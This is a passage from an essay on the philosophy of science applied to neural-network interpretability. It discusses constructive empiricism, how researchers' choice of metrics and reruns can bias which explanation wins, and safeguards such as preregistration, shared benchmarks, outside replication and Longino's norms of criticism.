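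They hold that a network has one underlying explanation, made up of its internal computations, and that a proposed explanation is faithful to the extent that its steps match those computations. They therefore don't conclude that any explanation is as good as any other. People with different purposes can reasonably want different summaries of the underlying explanation, but a summary that doesn't match the computations is unfaithful whatever its purpose.

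Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic stance that gives up on a unique explanation. If several explanations let people predict a network, control it or make decisions about it, the pragmatist doesn't need to choose among them. They also offer stricter criteria for anyone who thinks uniqueness matters, for example because a single explanation gives a sense of understanding. They cite psychological research suggesting that people prefer one coherent account and feel uneasy without a definite conclusion. The demand for a single winner may partly reflect this human need rather than the evidence. But incompatible explanations can't all be true, so a pragmatist who keeps several has to say what accepting them means.

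### Accepting an explanation without believing it

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the main statement of constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen argued that accepting a theory means committing to work with it, but does not require believing what it says beyond the observable facts. He treated simplicity and explanatory power as reasons to work with a theory, not reasons to think it true. On this view, a researcher could choose between two equally predictive dictionaries by asking which is easier to work with.

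Van Fraassen's view gives values a legitimate role while keeping them out of belief, but it requires a line between what is observable and what is not. He drew that line at what people can perceive without instruments. The moons of Jupiter are observable because someone could travel there and see them, whereas electrons are not. This line doesn't suit neural networks, because researchers can read every activation exactly even though nobody can perceive one unaided.

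Moving the line between what is observable and what isn't changes which explanations are acceptable. Both algorithms for the hand-built XOR network are acceptable if only its outputs on normal inputs count as observable, but only the OR/AND algorithm is acceptable if its outputs after swaps count too. A constructive empiricist therefore has to choose which tests to use, as everyone else does.

Another difficulty concerns prompts that nobody will ever send. Van Fraassen required a theory to be right about what actually happens, including in the future, but not about what would have happened in other circumstances. Engineers often need to know the latter, for instance whether a model would have refused if a prompt had been worded differently. They can make this a question about an actual event by running the other wording, but only if they think of that wording.

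Constructive empiricism also fits badly with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability, which requires an explanation to refer to things really present in the model. A dictionary that someone accepts only as a convenient tool would not meet this requirement. It could still be useful, as long as its users don't then claim that the model "represents" its entries.

### How values distort a ranking

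Supporters of the value-free ideal reasonably fear wishful thinking. People who want a model to be safe may look less hard for mistakes in an explanation that suggests it is. Suppose two explanations are equally good, so each has a 50 per cent chance of winning any one analysis. A team that repeats the analysis once, only when its own explanation loses, will report a win 75 per cent of the time without falsifying anything.

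Choosing the metric after seeing the results has a larger effect. With five independent metrics, the chance that the team's explanation wins on at least one is:

1 − (1/2)⁵ = 31/32, or about 97 per cent

Real metrics overlap, so the true figure would be lower. But a team can also choose among description languages, baselines, kinds of alignment map and cut-offs, and each choice gives it another chance to win.

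The argument from inductive risk doesn't excuse any of this. High stakes are a reason to demand more evidence, not to overestimate the evidence we have. If an explanation has a probability of 0.8 and the threshold for accepting it is 0.9, a company's wish to release its model doesn't make the explanation more probable.

Rudner thought that scientists who pretend not to make value judgements make worse ones, because they make them unconsciously and haphazardly. He proposed that objectivity lies at least partly in being precise about which value judgements people make in an inquiry and which others they might have made.

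### What safeguards can and can't do

The easiest safeguard is to state the purpose before ranking anything. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to specify the quantity that would answer their question, and then to check whether the experiment measures it. Researchers studying refusals, for instance, would say whether they mean the average effect of a change or its effect on one prompt. A purpose can also determine a criterion, as in *Structuring Sparsity*, where the requirements of classifiers determined how much error to tolerate. However, someone can still state a purpose that suits their favourite method, or one as vague as "understanding".

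Fixing the criteria in advance makes it harder to choose a metric after the results are in. Medical researchers often register their outcome measures before a trial for this reason. In interpretability, a shared benchmark partly serves this purpose, because the inventor of a new method doesn't choose the measures. *SAEBench* applied a wider set of measures to sparse autoencoders and showed that the usual scores are a poor guide to practical performance, which a team reporting only those scores would have missed.

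Researchers who set their criteria in advance can still choose the wrong ones. If Zhong and colleagues had registered their tests for Clock and Pizza before training any networks, the tests still would not have distinguished a Clock from a torus, because nobody had thought of the torus. A strict plan could also stop researchers from using a better test they think of halfway through. It seems best to let them add tests as long as they say which ones they added later.

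In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argues that values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but may not stand in for evidence as reasons to believe a claim. Google DeepMind's interpretability team acted in this spirit when it published negative results on sparse autoencoders, a method in which it had invested heavily.

People can obey Douglas's rule and still reach the verdict they want by adjusting the costs. A company might sincerely believe that wrongly accepting an explanation is three times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, while a regulator thinks it is nine times as bad. If the explanation has a 0.8 probability of being correct, the company accepts it and the regulator rejects it. Researchers can't settle which ratio is right, but they can report that the verdict changes at a ratio of four, just as they can report the range of weights over which a ranking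 holds. The company and the regulator would then know that they disagree about costs, not about the network.

Longino relies on criticism from people with different values. She sets four conditions for a scientific community:

- It has recognised places for criticism.
- Its members respond to criticism and sometimes change their minds.
- It has public standards that critics can appeal to, and can also criticise.
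- Intellectual authority is roughly equal, though not regardless of expertise.

The 2025 argument over alignment maps met at least the first two conditions, since Geiger and colleagues, who defend causal abstraction, accepted and responded to the theorem that Sutter, Minder and colleagues had proved.

She also thinks values can guide which theories researchers develop without affecting how they judge the evidence. If a well-supported theory has harmful social consequences, that is, in her view, a reason to develop an alternative that fits the facts equally well, but not a direct reason to reject the theory. Her example is the genetic explanation of racial differences in IQ scores. Even if the arguments for it were faultless by the standards of behaviour genetics, someone committed to equality would have reason to explore another explanation, such as anxiety about performance. Similarly, a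 researcher who worries that an explanation gives false reassurance about a model could look for a rival that predicts trouble and test the two against each other. This is especially useful in interpretability because researchers often overlook alternatives.

Longino warns that assumptions everyone shares escape criticism, and may even gain strength because they have survived in a community that criticises other things well. The studies that Geiger and colleagues list all used linear maps, and so shared the assumption that networks store variables linearly. Critics from outside the field might question it, but there may be none who know enough about the subject. Even when critics show that an assumption is optional, Longino thinks the community only has to be less confident in it, not abandon it.

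Replication by outsiders can catch errors that the original team did not want to find. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues could challenge the supposed Clock because Zhong and colleagues had published their networks. An outside team that only repeated the original tests would probably have got the same answer.

The sociologist Harry Collins described a related problem that he called the experimenters' regress. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, we need a reliable instrument to know whether a result is correct, but we may have no way to tell that the instrument is reliable except by its correct results. Collins's main example was the search for gravitational waves in the 1970s. Allan Franklin, a physicist turned philosopher of science, replied that scientists can break the circle with checks such as calibration, which means testing the instrument on something they already understand.

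Interpretability researchers can often do this because they can build or train networks whose workings they know, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with their two-rule models. This calibration gives less assurance about large language models, which may work in ways that no small model does.

Replication cannot determine how much accuracy to give up for a shorter explanation. Two laboratories could measure the same accuracy and length for explanations A and B and still recommend different ones.
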